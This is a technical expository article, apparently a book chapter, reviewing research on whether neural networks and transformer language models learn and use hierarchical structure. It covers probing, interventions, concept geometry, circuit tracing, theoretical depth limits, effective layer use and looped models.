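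### Predicting groups instead of tokens

A network's prediction target can matter even more than its architecture. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (Korchinski, Favero and Wyart, 2026) compares predicting tokens with predicting a network's own internal representations, as LeCun's JEPA does. On the Random Hierarchy Model with L levels, token prediction needs about m^(L+1) examples to recover the hidden levels below the label, while predicting representations needs about m^3, regardless of the number of levels. With m = 4 and six levels, that is 16,384 examples for token prediction and 64 for representation prediction, again before multiplying by a factor that depends on the vocabulary.

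The number of examples needed depends on how many rules separate what the learner groups from what it predicts, because each rule multiplies that number by m. To find the lowest groups, the learner can look at how each block relates to a symbol in a neighbouring block, which is three rules away. Each higher level adds another rule to the path if the learner keeps predicting visible symbols, but the path stays at three rules if it predicts the neighbouring group instead.

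Korchinski and colleagues proved this for an algorithm that groups blocks by their contexts, under assumptions about the grammar. They then built a stack of small networks, each predicting the groups found by the one below, and trained the whole stack together by gradient descent. The number of examples it needed grew as about m^2.9, close to the predicted m^3.

They found the same growth in data2vec, an existing method in which a single network predicts its own representations of hidden parts of the input. Their explanation is that the network's targets become more abstract as it learns, so it learns successively higher levels of the hierarchy without a separate module for each. They conclude that a stack such as LeCun's H-JEPA is largely redundant.

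Like the V-JEPA results, this is stronger evidence for predicting representations than for stacking predictors, though the test covered only recognising structure in strings, not planning.

### How far real data resemble these grammars

The Random Hierarchy Model is much simpler than language. Every symbol has the same number of parts, so every string has the same length and the same tree shape, and the learner never has to work out where a phrase begins. Each block also has only one possible meaning, whereas in English "the complex houses" looks like a noun phrase until "forty families" follows and "houses" turns out to be the verb.

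Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, removed some of these simplifications. In their grammars each symbol becomes either two or three others, so strings vary in length, have many possible trees and can be ambiguous. They devised an algorithm that finds the rules from how often adjacent pairs and triples occur with each label. From it they predicted that the number of examples needed grows as a power of the number of rules and the size of the vocabulary. Convolutional networks and transformers matched the prediction, so networks can learn hidden levels even when the tree is not fixed.

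Even these grammars have the same number of levels on every branch, whereas the subject of an English sentence can be "she" or a noun with several clauses nested inside it. The grammars are also context-free, so the ways a symbol can expand do not depend on what surrounds it. But in a story, what a character can plausibly say depends on what has happened to her.

The most important assumption is probably that the rules are random, because random rules nearly always leave some correlation between the parts and the whole. Parley and colleagues note that learning long inputs becomes virtually impossible if someone chooses the rules to remove those correlations. Much of ordinary language has them. An article containing the word "goalkeeper" is probably about sport, and a review containing "dreadful" is probably negative, so a network can learn something from the parts before it understands the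 whole. Other tasks, such as long calculations, are closer to parity. A single wrong sign can change the answer, and one intermediate digit may reveal almost nothing about it. For such tasks, the theory predicts that training on final answers alone will progress slowly, even with a deep network and a lot of data.

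## Whether trained language models represent hierarchies

The theory describes when gradient training can find hidden levels in artificial strings. Researchers have to test a particular network to learn whether its training has found such levels. Some tests can show only that a structure is present in the network's vectors, while others can show that the network uses it.

### Probing and intervention

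A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the hidden vectors of a finished network, whose own weights stay fixed. To find out whether a model represents the number of a sentence's subject, for example, they collect its vectors at the verb for thousands of sentences, label each "singular" or "plural", and fit the weights W and b in

q = softmax(W·h + b)

where h is the hidden vector and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the probe gives the right label for new sentences, h contains the information. Researchers usually keep the probe this simple because a more powerful one might work out the answer for itself.

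A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information. Suppose the second number in h is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but every later weight that multiplies it is zero. The probe could distinguish plural from singular subjects perfectly, but the model would produce the same words without that number.

An intervention changes h while the model runs, for instance by flipping that second number, to test whether the output changes. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) notes that probing cannot verify such an effect. It also warns that interventions learned from data can overfit, so they need testing on unfamiliar kinds of sentence.

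### Tree nodes in hidden states

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained transformers the size of the smallest GPT-2 on strings from grammars they had designed. In the hardest grammars, each level below the root has only three symbols, and each symbol becomes two or three symbols on the next level down. After six steps, a string can have up to 729 tokens. Short passages fit many different trees, so a parser has to consider long stretches at once. One of these grammars probably generates more than 10^80 strings, far too many to memorise.

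The transformers saw only the strings. A linear probe then had to name the symbol above each token at every level of the tree. In the hardest grammar, it did so with these accuracies:

| Level of the tree | Trained transformer | Untrained transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Just above the tokens | 100% | 71% |
| Two above | 98% | 50% |
| Three above | 95% | 45% |
| Four above | 93% | 59% |
| Just below the root | 94% | 69% |

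The last column is an essential control because it shows how well a probe can do with no learned structure. Training added 25 to 51 percentage points.

This probe could combine vectors from the whole string. A narrower probe, limited to the last token of each phrase and sometimes its neighbours, also worked well. So although a transformer has no separate place to store a phrase, these models stored a summary of each phrase at its end.

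Allen-Zhu and Li also found that tokens at the ends of phrases gave extra attention to the ends of the nearest earlier phrases. A parser that joins neighbouring phrases would need to do this, so they concluded that the model runs something like dynamic programming, which solves a long string by combining solutions for shorter pieces. But they also tested a variant whose attention was a fixed average over earlier tokens and could not single out phrase endings. The probe recovered the tree from this variant almost as accurately, with 93.5% accuracy just below the root. The attention pattern is therefore not necessary for encoding the tree, though it may still contribute to the model's predictions.

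A later experiment connects the probe's readings more closely to performance. Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside-Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, trained transformers to supply the last token of strings whose trees could take 1,872 shapes. The loss fell in stages, at levels that he could calculate from the grammar. At first the models used only the two preceding tokens and could not tell whether the last three tokens formed a unit or only the last two did. The predicted loss for this stage is

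ln 2 + 0.75 · ln 2 ≈ 1.21

Once a model can distinguish the two cases, about two candidates for the last token remain, so the loss should fall to ln 2, or 0.69. The loss fell to this level when a probe could first decode the hidden symbol above the preceding group of three. It dropped further as symbols higher in the tree became decodable, and the most abstract symbols appeared around the middle layers.

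A model can't get below one of these plateaus without some information about the hidden symbols, so the falling loss shows that it uses such information in some form. But Parley did not intervene on the vectors, so the model may not rely on the particular encoding his probes found. In *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024) found that transformers that fill in missing tokens also learn short-range structure before long-range structure.

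Results for natural language are less clear, partly because linguists disagree about the correct trees. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review that covers 147 studies using probes, reports that these studies find syntactic information at similar rates across different kinds of phenomena. But its statistical model of accuracy scores associates parts of speech and other word properties with scores about 12 points higher, and hierarchical structure with scores about 6 points lower.

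### The grammatical rule and the word-order rule

Researchers can also test for hierarchy from a network's outputs, using sentences for which a hierarchical rule and a flat one give different answers. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, trained networks to turn statements into questions, such as "the newts do see my yak who does fly" into "do the newts see my yak who does fly?" A network could learn to move either the main clause's auxiliary verb or the first auxiliary in the sentence, because both rules fitted every question in the training data.

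The two rules give different questions for the test sentences. For "your zebras that don't dance do chuckle", the hierarchical rule gives "do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?" and the word-order rule gives "don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?" In another task, the networks put verbs into the present tense. Given "my zebra by the yaks swam", a network that makes the verb agree with its subject produces "swims", while one that uses the nearest noun produces "swim".

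McCoy and colleagues trained each design 100 times from different random starts. The table gives the median share of test sentences on which a recurrent network followed the hierarchical rule, with and without a tree-shaped architecture:

| Network | Questions | Tense |
|---|---|---|
| Reads word by word | 1% | 4% |
| Reads word by word, with brackets marking the phrases | 35% | 0% |
| Tree-shaped, with the wrong trees | 5% | 7% |
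| Tree-shaped, with the correct trees | 99% | 94% |

Some other word-by-word designs favoured the hierarchical rule for questions, but none did for tense. Both kinds of network could learn either rule when the training data clearly supported it, but when the data fit both rules, the word-by-word networks usually didn't learn the hierarchical one. McCoy and colleagues concluded that generalising as people do may require syntactic structure in the architecture.

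*Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that ordinary transformers can learn to generalize hierarchically if they train for long enough. Earlier researchers had stopped training when accuracy on familiar kinds of sentence levelled off, and reported less than 20% accuracy on new kinds. Murty and colleagues continued for 300,000 steps, and average accuracy on the same tasks rose to about 80%, with several runs nearly perfect. The weights keep changing after accuracy levels off because a model that gives the right word a probability of 0.9 counts as correct but still has an error of 0.11.

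They called this late improvement structural grokking. They also measured how closely a tree-shaped calculation could reproduce what each transformer did. Models with the best depth for grokking scored highest on this measure, but even the models that failed on the new sentences had internal trees close to the correct syntax. Finding roughly the right tree in a network therefore doesn't show that the network uses it.

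The training objective had also changed since the 2020 experiments. McCoy's networks learned only to produce the output sentence, while Murty's learned to predict every word, including those of the input. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) compared five training objectives. Only predicting every word led to high scores on all the tasks, though the average for English questions was only about 75%. A recurrent network trained this way also learned the hierarchical rule for questions. The training objective therefore accounted for some of what had looked like a gap in the architecture.

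The training data also affected which rule the models learned. Although the questions fitted both rules equally well, the rest of the data did not. The models were also trained to copy statements, some of which had one clause in the middle of another, as in "my unicorn who doesn't sing does move". In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) varied the copied statements and trained 50 models on each set. No model learned the hierarchical rule for questions without these centre-embedded sentences, and the models strongly favoured that rule when all the copied statements were of this kind.

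With mixed data, some models switched back and forth between the rules during training, and models with different random starts ended with different rules. All of them had perfect accuracy on familiar sentences, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the difference. This result only partly supports the scaling camp, because hierarchy emerged without a built-in tree, but not reliably unless the data favoured it.

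Ahuja and colleagues also found that one network can contain both rules. They took a partly trained model that followed the hierarchical rule on 30% of the test sentences and switched off some of its attention heads to look for smaller networks inside it. They found one set of heads that followed the hierarchical rule on every test sentence and another that never did, although both were perfect on sentences like those in the training data. The same procedure found neither rule in untrained networks. When the training data included 10,000 examples that fitted only the hierarchical rule, the researchers could no longer find a set of heads that followed the word-order rule.

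Switching off heads is an intervention, so it shows that these parts can produce the behaviour by themselves, but not how much each contributes when all the heads are working. The search for the hierarchical set also used 100 test sentences, which guided it towards a particular kind of answer.

### Whether GPT-2 relies on its syntax heads

The models in those experiments were small and trained on artificial sentences. GPT-2, which was trained on web text, has four attention heads that tend to connect a verb with its subject. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (Timkey and Linzen, 2026) tests whether GPT-2's predictions depend on these heads. In "The woman by the window is", the next word might be "amused", which suits the woman, or "dusty", which suits the window. If GPT-2 uses the four heads to identify the subject, making them attend only to "window" should make "dusty" more likely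 than "amused".

They measured the preference on a scale where 1 means that the model behaves as if the woman were the only noun and 0 as if the window were. Suppose that, when "amused" and "dusty" are the only options, the model gives "amused" a probability of 0.9 after "The woman is" and 0.1 after "The window is". If it gives 0.7 after the full sentence, the score is

(0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75

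GPT-2's average score was 0.94. When the researchers forced the four syntax heads to attend to the wrong noun, the score fell to 0.72, so the model still favoured the true subject. They then did the same to random sets of four other heads. The syntax heads did not have a reliably larger effect than those sets on the preference measure. Their effect was reliably larger, but only just, on a measure that used the probabilities of all possible next words.

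The most likely explanation is that GPT-2 has other sources of information about the subject. Timkey and Linzen suggest that the heads may also have mattered earlier in training. Their experiment shows that a head whose attention matches grammatical relations may not be where the model processes grammar. But it covers only 48 sentences of one type and the smallest GPT-2, so it doesn't show that syntax heads are unimportant in current models.

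Research on newer models has begun to combine the two methods. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) examines how 13 models encode clause boundaries. It then alters their activations and measures how the probe's reading changes in nearby layers. The effects are concentrated near the layer where the probe's signal is strongest, but the study does not measure whether the models' choice of words changes. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) argues that representations become readable before they become causal. If so, a probe could find a structure in a partly trained model that does not yet use it.

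### Categories as directions

Hierarchies of categories may have a simpler form inside a model than sentence trees do. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024), Kiho Park and colleagues proposed that concepts correspond to directions and that their hierarchy takes the form of right angles, or orthogonality, a claim that *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) summarises. Here is how this would look with three numbers per concept:

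| Concept | Vector | Step from the concept above |
|---|---|---|
| Animal | (1, 0, 0) | |
| Mammal | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Dog | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |

The step from "mammal" to "dog" is at right angles to the "mammal" vector (their dot product is zero), so adding it doesn't change how strongly the result points towards "mammal" or "animal". A model with this geometry could switch from dogs to cats without changing what it represents about mammals, which is how inheritance between categories should work.

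*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports close agreement with this pattern for pairs of concepts from WordNet, a database that lists nouns under broader nouns. The average cosine between a concept and the one above it was about 0.72. (A cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) The cosine between the broader concept and the step from it to the narrower one was about zero, as the orthogonality claim predicts. These figures imply that the step from a broader concept to a narrower one, such as from "mammal" to "dog", is typically about as long as the broader concept's vector.

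Orthogonality can be weaker evidence of hierarchy than it looks. Two random vectors of 4,096 numbers usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, and *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that semantically unrelated concepts also tend to be nearly orthogonal. So if the "dog" vector is the "mammal" vector plus almost anything else, the difference between them ("dog" minus "mammal") will be nearly orthogonal to "mammal". It is more informative that "dog" contains the whole of "mammal". If the two vectors were unrelated but equally long, the cosine between the difference and "mammal" would be about −0.71. Even this evidence would be weaker if researchers computed the "mammal" vector by averaging the vectors of various mammals, because the average difference would then be orthogonal to it by arithmetic alone.

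Another problem is that training does not determine the angles between vectors. A language model scores each possible next word by taking the dot product of its hidden vector and a vector for that word. Doubling the first number in every word vector and halving the first number in every hidden vector would leave all the scores the same. But the word vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles, would become (2, 1) and (2, −1), which have a cosine of 0.6 instead of 0. Any claim about right angles therefore depends on how one chooses to measure angles.

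*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) disputes both how exact the pattern is and what explains it. The paper derives a hierarchical geometry from how often words appear near one another and finds it in word2vec, an older method that gives each word a single fixed vector. The vectors vary most along directions that separate broad categories, and less along directions that separate finer ones. The same pattern appears in large language models, but it does not require concepts to be exactly orthogonal.

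This supports the view that category levels can emerge from ordinary text without anyone building them in. But if word2vec also represents these levels, finding them in a language model is poor evidence that the model reasons with categories. A better test would be to remove the "mammal" component from the model's representation of "dog" and check whether it still predicts that dogs feed their young on milk.

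### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) did make such a change to an intermediate step in a calculation. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". It could have learned a direct association between the two cities, or it could first identify the state as Texas and then find its capital.

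To tell which, the researchers looked for features, patterns of activity that respond to something recognisable, such as Texas. *Circuit Tracing* (2025) describes their method. They train a replacement model that imitates the original's MLP layers with more interpretable parts, then graph how the features contribute to one another. The graph for this question had paths from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin".

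The graph describes the replacement model, which only approximates the original, so the steps in the graph are hypotheses about the original model. The researchers tested these hypotheses by changing features in the original. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, the model answered "Sacramento".

This is much stronger evidence than a probe could give. The model turned "the state containing Dallas", which is part of a longer phrase, into a value that the next step used. The next step also worked when given a value it would not normally have received for this question. The model therefore built a larger unit and used it as a unit, which resembles the sensitivity to structure that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought a network could have only by implementing symbols.

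It also helps explain why the GPT-2 experiment had a weak effect. Timkey and Linzen redirected one route by which information about the subject might travel, so other routes could still carry it, whereas Anthropic's researchers replaced the information itself.

The Texas result involves only two steps, and success on a chosen question doesn't show how often the model works this way. A review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* points out that the researchers grouped related features by hand to make the graphs readable. The original paper also reports that, when writing rhymed poetry, the model plans its output before it begins a line. This is a small example of a longer-term goal guiding individual words, but it is much simpler than planning a journey.

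### Two networks that draw the same picture

A network that gives the right outputs may still be badly organised internally. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues argue that researchers too readily assume that larger models have better representations. Their main example compares small networks that each take a pixel's coordinates and return its colour. One, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained another by gradient descent to draw the same skull.

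The Picbreeder network and the trained network produced nearly identical pictures, but changing their weights had very different effects. In the Picbreeder network, some single weights controlled meaningful features, such as how far the mouth was open. In the trained network, changing a weight tended to distort the skull in ways that didn't correspond to its parts.

A simpler picture shows how this can happen. Suppose a face has an eye on each side of its centre line, where x = 0. One program colours a point if

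2 < |x| < 4

and another colours it if

2 < x < 4 or −4 < x < −2

The two programs draw the same eyes. Changing the 4 in the first program to 5 widens both eyes, but making the same change to the first 4 in the second program widens only one. This is because the second program stores the eye width twice and doesn't specify that the two values should match.

Kumar and colleagues call this kind of duplication fracture. They also describe entanglement, in which parts that should be independent affect one another, so that widening an eye might also bend the jaw. They hypothesise that gradient training tends to produce both. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) explains that ordinary tests can miss the problem because two representations may match in everything researchers observe and still respond differently to an intervention.

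If this is right, a model could score well at every level of a hierarchy without having reusable parts, which would make later learning harder. For example, a system that stored the idea of an eye once could apply anything new it learned about eyes to both eyes, while a system with a fractured representation might have to learn it separately for each.

The skull comparison shows that gradient descent can reproduce a picture well while representing it badly, but it does not establish that this happens in language models, which are trained on varied data. The trained network had to reproduce only one picture, so nothing rewarded it for treating the mouth as a separate part. Training on thousands of skulls with open and closed mouths would have favoured a single control for the mouth. The Picbreeder network also had a different history, since visitors had selected its ancestors for many different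 pictures.

Fracture remains a hypothesis for large models, and the evidence is indirect and mixed. GPT-2 could still identify a subject after researchers redirected its syntax heads, which suggests that it stores some information more than once. The hypothesis predicts this duplication, but duplication can also make a model more robust. Changing the Texas features altered the answer sensibly, which is evidence against fracture. A more direct test would be to change one such feature and check whether all the answers that depend on it change consistently, including the capital of Texas, its governor and its neighbouring states.

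## How much nesting a fixed number of layers can handle

Finding the capital of the state that contains Dallas takes two dependent steps, because the second needs the result of the first. A transformer can do both in one pass, but its number of layers limits how many dependent steps it can do. Each layer processes all positions at once and uses only what the layers below have produced, so a result from layer 12 is first available to layer 13. A model with 80 layers can therefore do at most 80 rounds of work that build on one another before it produces a token. Making the model wider lets it do more in each round but doesn't increase the number of rounds.

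Eighty rounds can complete far more than 80 steps if the steps can be regrouped so that many run at the same time. Adding eight numbers one at a time takes seven additions in sequence, but adding them in pairs, and then adding the sums in pairs, takes three rounds. How much nesting a fixed number of layers can handle depends on how far the task's steps can be regrouped in this way.

### Matching brackets

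Theorists often study nesting with strings of brackets, a very simple language in which it can go on forever. Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, worked out weights that let a transformer check brackets of several types nested up to D deep, using D + 1 layers. In each layer, every unmatched opening bracket attends to the nearest unmatched bracket on its right, and every unmatched closing bracket to the nearest on its left. If the two form a pair of the same type, the layer marks them as matched. If one opens and the other closes but their types differ, it records an error. Here is what happens to a string with three levels:

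| Layer | Brackets still unmatched |
|---|---|
| Input | ( { } { } ) |
| After layer 1 | ( { } ) |
| After layer 2 | |
| After layer 3 | none |

A fourth layer checks that nothing is left over. The number of layers needed depends only on how deep the nesting goes, so a thousand pairs side by side would need just two layers.

The attention score from a closing bracket to an earlier position j is j/8 − m, where 8 is the length of the string and m is 1 if the bracket at j is matched and 0 if it is unmatched. In the second layer, the scores from the } in position 5 to positions 1 through 4 are 1/8, 2/8, −5/8 and −4/8, so it attends to the { in position 2, which has the highest score.

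This method fails if the nesting is more than D levels deep. *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) had already proved that no fixed number of layers can handle unlimited nesting with hard attention, where each head attends to exactly one position. The proof fixes a small share of the symbols so that they capture the heads' attention. The output then depends on at most c of the other symbols, and c stays the same however long the string is. If c were 50 and the string had 10,000 brackets, thousands of brackets would have no effect on the answer, although changing one of them could unbalance the string.

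Real models use soft attention, which averages over many positions, and Hahn proved a weaker result for them. Changing one symbol in a string of length n changes the final vector by at most a constant divided by n. When changing a single bracket changes the correct answer, the network's confidence therefore falls as strings get longer, but it might still favor the correct answer. Hahn notes that proving equally strong limits for soft attention would settle a major open problem in complexity theory.

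Layer normalisation, the rescaling step in real models, can magnify such small differences. Yao and colleagues use it in a second design, which predicts the next bracket with only two layers for any chosen D. The first layer counts how many brackets are open at each position, and the second finds the latest opening bracket at the current depth. In the string ( { [ ] the depths are 1, 2, 3 and 2. The latest opening bracket at depth 2 is the {, so a closing bracket here must be }. As strings get longer, the network needs more digits of precision to tell positions apart.

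Trained networks did not match these designs at first. Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020), in *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, reported 58.82% accuracy on long strings with two types of bracket. Yao and colleagues, using bounded nesting and a simpler way of encoding positions, reached near-perfect accuracy on strings longer than those in training. They also cite evidence that people rarely embed clauses in the middle of one another more than three deep. Hahn's limit therefore hardly matters for the grammar of ordinary sentences.

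### Tasks that need more layers as they grow

Brackets are easy partly because a single layer can count. Counting doesn't help with tasks like following five cups while someone shuffles them, because the result depends on the order of the moves. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, explain that no fixed number of layers can solve such tasks at every length, assuming a standard but unproven conjecture in complexity theory. They then prove that the number of layers needs to grow only with the logarithm of the length.

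The method combines neighbouring moves. Any two shuffles in a row are equivalent to one combined shuffle, so each round can halve the number that remain, and 1,000 moves take ten rounds. This is a hierarchy like Hora's in Simon's parable, with each pair of subassemblies becoming a single part. One version of the construction needs

4 · ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5

layers for n moves, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. That is 29 layers for 64 moves and 77 for 262,144.

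A similar method checks whether a route connects two stations on a map. Each round joins pairs of routes that meet, doubling the maximum length of the routes the network has found. For 128 stations this takes 32 layers, the number in many small language models. The method also needs n³ blank tokens as working space, where n is the number of stations, or about 2.1 million tokens in this case.

Merrill and Sabharwal also trained transformers on 100 million sequences of the shuffling task, allowing only 60 of the 120 possible rearrangements. For each model size, they recorded the longest sequence on which the best run was at least 95% accurate. Doubling that length took 4.8 more layers, while doubling the width of a six-layer model added only about seven moves. Their fitted curves predict that handling 100 moves takes about 16 layers at a width of 512, but a width of roughly 840,000 with six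 layers. The second figure is far outside the range they tested, but it shows that width is a poor substitute for depth on this task.

Parsing by arbitrary rules takes more computation. *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026) proves that repeating a block of layers about log N times is enough to check an N-symbol string against any context-free grammar, meaning one in which a symbol can be expanded regardless of the symbols around it. The network also needs about N⁶ blank tokens, or 64 million for a string of 20 words, before constant factors. If the grammar gives every string at most one structure, about N³ blank tokens are enough (8,000 for 20 words), though the block must be repeated somewhat more times.

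In their experiments, transformers with extra passes and blank tokens scored four to eight percentage points higher than fixed-depth ones on the harder languages. These included strings with two types of bracket, even though two ordinary layers can in principle handle them.

### How trained models use their layers

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, asked whether deeper models build more complex results out of simpler ones or spread the same work over more layers. They mostly studied Llama 3.1 70B, an open 80-layer model from Meta, on ten school maths problems. They repeated many of the analyses on other Llama 3.1 models and the Qwen 3 family.

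Each layer adds to the residual stream, the running sum that passes up through the model. In Llama 3.1 70B, these additions become much smaller about halfway up. Most layers before that point partly cancel what is already in the stream, while later layers mostly strengthen it.

Next they skipped one layer at a time, passing its input on unchanged. Skipping a layer in the lower half disrupted the computations in the layers above. Skipping one in the upper half still affected the current prediction but had little effect on later layers, and even less on later tokens. If the upper layers were computing intermediate results, such as a subtotal in a maths problem, skipping one should have disrupted the computations for later tokens.

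The researchers also applied the model's output step to the vectors in intermediate layers, a technique called the logit lens. From about the middle of the network, the predictions quickly became similar to the final ones. The upper half therefore seems mainly to adjust next-token probabilities.

The researchers tested how long the model keeps using a token by replacing that token's vector in one layer with an uninformative average. When the model did sums, all the numbers mattered until about the middle of the network. If it had worked through the steps in order, it would have needed the numbers for the last step until a later layer than the numbers for the first. The pattern was less clear for questions that combine two facts, but the upper half of the network again made no visible contribution to solving them.

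They then computed a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect on later tokens. The score did not rise as maths problems got harder or as questions required combining more facts, with 20 questions tested at each level.

Finally, they trained linear maps to predict every layer of a 48-layer Qwen 2.5 model from every layer of a 28-layer one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so layer 24 of the larger model roughly matched layer 14 of the smaller one. If the larger model had used its extra layers for new kinds of computation, those layers should have been hard to predict from the smaller model.

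Yet deeper models perform better. Among 132 open models, the number of layers predicted benchmark scores even after allowing for width. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) concludes that most layers in language models act like an ensemble, reducing error by averaging many similar estimates. This would explain the benefit of depth without involving hierarchy.

The evidence from Csordás and colleagues is wide-ranging but limited. The main analyses use ten prompts, the comparison of layers covers one pair of models, and all the models are open ones that newer models have since surpassed. Qwen 3 32B did not fit the pattern, because it used all its layers and began to combine information from earlier tokens only at about layer 40.

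A good shortcut would also produce a flat depth score. In a long addition, doubling the number of steps may take only one more round, which would hardly change an average over 80 layers. This explanation is weaker for chains of facts, since a model can't look up an author's birthplace until it has identified the author.

The same study did find layers that build directly on one another. Some of these resemble induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. But Csordás and colleagues know of no evidence that a model uses the same mechanism sometimes alone and sometimes as part of a larger one, which would be the clearest sign of hierarchy in the model's computation.

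The transformer design may be only part of the problem. When the researchers trained small models from scratch on arithmetic, later steps did use later layers. The effect was stronger when the models learned to predict only the answers, not the questions too. This change raised accuracy on longer multiplication and division problems from 41% to 48% for an ordinary transformer, and from 36% to 63% for a network that reuses the same layers. Predicting unpredictable text may therefore take up layers that a model could otherwise use for reasoning, although the researchers inspected only four examples by hand.

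### Replications and a partial reply

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, repeated several of these analyses on Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Larger models used more layers, but roughly the same proportion of their total. That proportion was no higher for contest maths than for everyday sentence completion, and no higher in versions of the models trained to write long chains of thought.

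The proportion is uncertain. For the 14-billion-parameter model on sentence completion, the change from computing to refining came 58% of the way through the layers by one measure and 96% by another. For one small model, the same measure placed the change at layers 20 and 24 on two sets of questions but at layer 1 on a third. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable.

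Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, found that the first token of a multi-token answer needs more layers than the rest. An average over all the tokens in an answer could therefore hide the extra layers needed for the first one.

*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using questions with one-token answers. Each question is a short family story. For example, if Ann has a son, Ben, and Ben has a sister, Cara, then Cara is Ann's daughter. The questions get harder as the chain grows from two relationships to ten. Some of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B, began to favour the right answer several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. When chains were longer, models also generally began combining information from different words at an earlier layer.

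The effect was clearest in models that the researchers retrained fully on these stories, which needed more layers for longer chains. These models did worse on stories with 11 to 15 relationships than on the lengths they had trained on. Curth and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to use all their layers on the training stories and had none left for longer ones. Models in which the researchers changed only the attention weights coped with the longer stories, though those stories may contain shortcuts.

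This is a limited exception to the earlier finding. Trained transformers can use more layers for harder problems, but ordinary pretraining seems to promote this only weakly.

### Writing the steps out

Within a single pass, a model can't send a result from its top layer back to the bottom one. But it can write the result down as a token, which it then reads from the first layer up. An 80-layer model that writes 100 tokens can therefore do up to 8,000 steps that each depend on the one before. This probably explains why the reasoning models that Hu and colleagues tested wrote more instead of using more of their layers.

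Written steps take time because the model generates tokens one at a time. Each token also carries little information, at most 15.6 bits with a vocabulary of 50,257, while the vector that produced it has thousands of numbers. The model also has to learn which steps to write. Csordás and colleagues point out that papers rarely spell out their arithmetic, so ordinary text provides few examples.

Some tasks need fewer repetitions of a block of layers than written steps. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a number of repetitions proportional to log n is enough for the shuffling task, but that the same number of written steps is not, again assuming the standard conjecture. For 1,000 moves, a model that records the cups after every move would write 1,000 arrangements. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction would instead make ten passes through a block of eight layers and then use nine final layers, for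 a total of 89 layers.

### Running the same layers again

A looped model makes such repeated passes without writing anything. It keeps the full vectors between passes and needs no new parameters, but each pass takes as much computation as the first. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop the Loopies!*, argue that many comparisons have ignored this. Ouro, a looped language model from 2025, has 2.6 billion parameters and makes four passes, so they would compare it with an ordinary model of about 10.4 billion. Huginn, from the same year, has 3.5 billion parameters and makes 32 passes, so they would compare it with a model of 112 billion.

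They say that spending extra training computation on more parameters has usually worked better than spending it on loops. Their own model, Loopie, is meant to reverse that. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, and it runs every layer twice before moving on to the next. The table shows how they arrived at its size:

| Model | Stored layers | Width | Passes | Relative computation |
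|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reference model | 48 | 2,048 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Same computation, looped | 24 | 2,048 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Loopie | 27 | 2,304 | 2 | 1.42 |

Storing fewer layers saves memory during training, so each chip can process more text at once and work more efficiently. Gao and colleagues used the time saved to enlarge Loopie until each training step took about as long as the reference model's. They report that Loopie then performed substantially better.

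The comparison matches training time on the same hardware, but Loopie does about 42% more computation in its main layers. The developers also ran the test on their own model. If others can reproduce the result, looping can be worth the extra computation in practice, but the result doesn't show that a repeated layer achieves more per calculation than a new one.

Loopie doesn't remove the limit on dependent steps either. It always applies 54 layers, compared with 48 in the reference model, while the constructions for shuffling and parsing need the number of passes to grow with the input. Csordás and colleagues raise the further concern that if pretraining on text is what makes models use a fixed depth, looping alone won't teach them to use the extra passes.

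### Whether a hierarchy on the page counts

A written proof is hierarchical. Once a model has written that a lemma holds, it can cite the lemma in one line, so a long argument becomes a single unit in a longer one. But this hierarchy is in the text, and each pass of the network may contribute only a shallow step.

An assessment of what a system can do should include the text it writes, just as we count people as able to do long division even if they need paper. Hahn's theorem concerns a single pass of a particular kind of network, so it can't show that models which write and reread their work will fall short of general intelligence.

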